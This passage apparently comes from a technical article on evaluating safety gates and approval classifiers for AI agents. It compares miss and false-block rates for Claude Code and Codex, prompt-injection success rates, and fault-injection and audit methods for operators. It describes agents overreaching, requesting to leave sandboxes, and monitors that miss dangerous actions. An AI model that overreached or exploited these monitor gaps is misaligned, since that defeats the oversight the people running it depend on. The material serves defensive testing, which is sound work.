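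A plan check also can't detect what goes wrong after the robot starts moving. In simulations, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* compared a system that monitors the robot continuously with several alternatives, including one modelled on RoboGuard. All the methods that checked actions in advance were about equally good at stopping forbidden ones. When conditions changed during execution, only the continuous monitor detected any violations, catching 61.3 percent. With that monitor, the robot still continued unsafely in 22.2 percent of such cases, compared with 100 percent without governance.

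### Error rates for automatic approval

Developers of coding agents publish error rates for the models that approve actions in place of users, but the tests differ a great deal. Anthropic tested Claude Code's classifier on its employees' real tool calls and on two sets of harmful actions. It later tested the classifier on the dangerous command shown to paid testers and on synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate stress test with deliberately ambiguous tasks. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a post on a personal blog, relays OpenAI's figures for Codex.

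| System and test set | Misses | False blocks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, 52 real overreaching actions | 17% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | – | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, Apollo's attacks after improvements | 7% | – | Anthropic |
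| Claude Code, 253 actions in ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% | BestHub |
| Codex, overreaching actions | 9.7% | – | *When Policies Change Probabilities* |
| Codex, requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9% | *When Policies Change Probabilities* |

The miss rates for Claude Code range from 5.7 to 81 percent mainly because the tests contain different actions. An attempt to send a password file to a stranger is easier to recognise than a deletion that goes slightly beyond the user's request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. The stress test focused on this problem by placing permitted and forbidden targets close together. Its 81 percent miss rate includes actions that Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier, and the rate among actions the classifier reviewed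 was 70 percent.

The test of real actions is also imprecise because it is small. A 17 percent miss rate on 52 actions is compatible with a true rate between about 9 and 30 percent. That range includes Codex's 9.7 percent, so the results wouldn't show that Codex is better at stopping overreaching actions even if the two companies had used similar tests.

The false-block rates have different denominators. The 0.9 percent for Codex is a share of requests to leave its sandbox, and the same rejections are 0.07 percent of all actions. OpenAI measured approval on requests that users had accepted, but users accept nearly everything, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

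A figure from the payroll company Gusto in Anthropic's account is similarly ambiguous. About 10 percent of Gusto's sessions included a rejection, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But a classifier with a false-block rate of 0.4 percent would reject at least one action in about 10 percent of sessions with 26 reviewed actions each, even if the agent never did anything wrong. Someone would have to check a sample of the rejections to find out how many were correct.

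### Which figures are comparable

The most reliable comparisons come from tests that change only the gate. The airline tests with and without gates do this, as do AgentSpec's tests on the same household tasks. The airline gain of 12.4 points and RoboGuard's reduction of about 90 points can't be used to rank the two gates, because the first measures completed tasks for mostly ordinary customers and the second measures unsafe plans under attack.

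In the tester study, people and the classifier judged the same dangerous commands. The classifier had missed only 6 of the 143 commands that the testers refused, so requiring approval from both would have raised the detection rate from the classifier's 89.0 percent to 89.6 percent. The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change. Measurements of human review should therefore cover a whole working session.

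Attack success rates depend on both the model and the gate. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks that hid instructions in outside content succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the gate had almost nothing to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent with automatic review. This drop is stronger evidence that a review step helps, although the final rate was still higher than for the Claude models.

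*Shall We Approve?* (2026) makes comparisons between approval systems fairer by running the same agent in the same environment and replacing only the approval step. If a system rejects a command, the environment undoes the command and returns the reason to the agent. Claude Code's auto mode is an exception because it runs in its own program with its own rules, so some of the difference between its results and those of the other systems may come from the surrounding software.

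### Accepting a gate for use

Published error rates can help an operator choose a design, but the operator still has to test the gate with the operator's own tools and rules. Before testing, the operator should settle the rules, define each measure and set the limits the gate must meet, because it's easy to adjust a limit after seeing the result.

#### Inject faults

The operator deliberately causes the failures that the gate and fallback should handle, using test copies of the tools. For the booking agent, the tests might include these:

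| Injected fault | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes to cancel a protected reservation | The gate rejects the call and the reservation stays unchanged |
| A colleague changes the reservation just after the gate's check | The booking system refuses the outdated cancellation |
| The payment service charges the card but its reply is lost | The retry produces no second charge |
| The fare database becomes unreadable | The agent moves to Read mode |
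| The proposed call lacks a reservation number | The gate rejects it and lets the planner correct it |
| A tool fails on every attempt | Retries stop at the limit and a person receives the case |

Each test needs a matching run without the fault. Giving a second planner the same fault also helps show whether the planner is responsible for a failure. Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, did this with a simulated robot arm, using a language model and a fixed script as the two planners. With slipping grips, outdated positions and unreachable targets, both planners succeeded in the same 55 percent of 60 episodes, so a better planner would probably not have fixed the failures. When Joy corrupted the language model's output, a format check caught the error and ended the episode, so no episode succeeded. The check kept bad commands away from the arm, but the system needed a fallback that asked the model for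 a new plan. The script succeeded every time in this condition, but only because its plans didn't pass through the corrupted step.

The operator also has to confirm that each fault occurred as intended. Joy's sensor delay was supposed to reach 1.5 seconds but never exceeded 0.5 seconds, because the simulator had stored no older data. Without that check, the robot would have appeared to tolerate three times the delay it actually faced.

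#### Replay recorded runs

Replaying past work through the gate shows how often it would have rejected ordinary actions. The gate needs the database as it was at the time of each action, since current fare conditions could change its decision. The recordings should also be newer than those the designer used to write the rules. Pal and Bhattacharya used the earliest 80 percent of about 250,000 purchasing cases to build a simulated agent and the remaining 20 percent to test it.

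Even a large log may contain few examples of unusual decisions. When the researchers grouped decisions in that purchasing log by type of purchase, value and who was acting, 12.5 percent fell into groups with fewer than 1,000 decisions. The operator should report results for rare decisions separately and keep human approval where the log contains too few of them. Replay also can't show what the agent would do after a rejection, so the operator needs new runs to measure task success.

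#### Audit each gate's decisions

Someone who knows the rules should review each gate's rejections separately, because an overall average can hide a gate that is usually wrong. In the airline study, 257 of the 320 rejections by the five gates were correct, an overall precision of 80 percent, but the baggage gate's precision was 5 percent.

Submitting known violations in the test environment is a more efficient way to find a gate's misses than randomly sampling the actions it allowed, and reviewing rejections doesn't reveal misses at all. In the earlier example with 5 harmful actions in 1,000, only about one allowed action in 2,000 is harmful, so a random sample of 1,000 allowed actions has a 40 percent chance of containing any. If the gate instead blocks all of 59 independent test violations, its miss rate for violations of that kind is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. The result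 doesn't extend to other kinds of violation, so each rule needs its own test set.

#### Disable the gate service

In separate tests, the operator should stop the gate service, delay its replies beyond the time limit and make it return unreadable answers. With a fail-closed gate, no action that needs approval should take effect, but stop commands should still work. When the service returns, the gate should recheck requests that waited during the outage, because the reservations may have changed. With a fail-open gate like those in the airline study, the system should record every unchecked action and alert staff at once. In both cases, the operator should measure how long someone takes to notice the fault.

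Outages also belong in the false-block rate. A fail-closed gate that is unavailable for one hour in a 30-day month blocks about 0.14 percent of actions during the outage, if work is spread evenly. If the gate otherwise wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of actions, the outage more than doubles its false-block rate.

#### Repeat after every model change

The operator should repeat the tests with and without the gate after any change to the model, the prompt, the tools or the gate's rules. A new model can make different mistakes and respond differently to rejections. In the airline study, the gate rejected at least one action in 33 percent of runs with gpt-4o-mini and 17 percent with gpt-5.2. A drop like this could mean that the new model proposes fewer forbidden actions, or that the gate misses them because the model writes its calls differently. To find out which, the operator can resubmit the known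 violations in the new model's format and check whether the gate still rejects them.

The comparison needs enough tasks to detect a change that matters. If an agent succeeds in about 60 percent of tasks, testing each version on its own set of 1,000 tasks gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 points on either side of the measured difference. Running both versions on the same tasks usually narrows the interval. With 50 tasks, the comparison could easily miss a 5-point loss.
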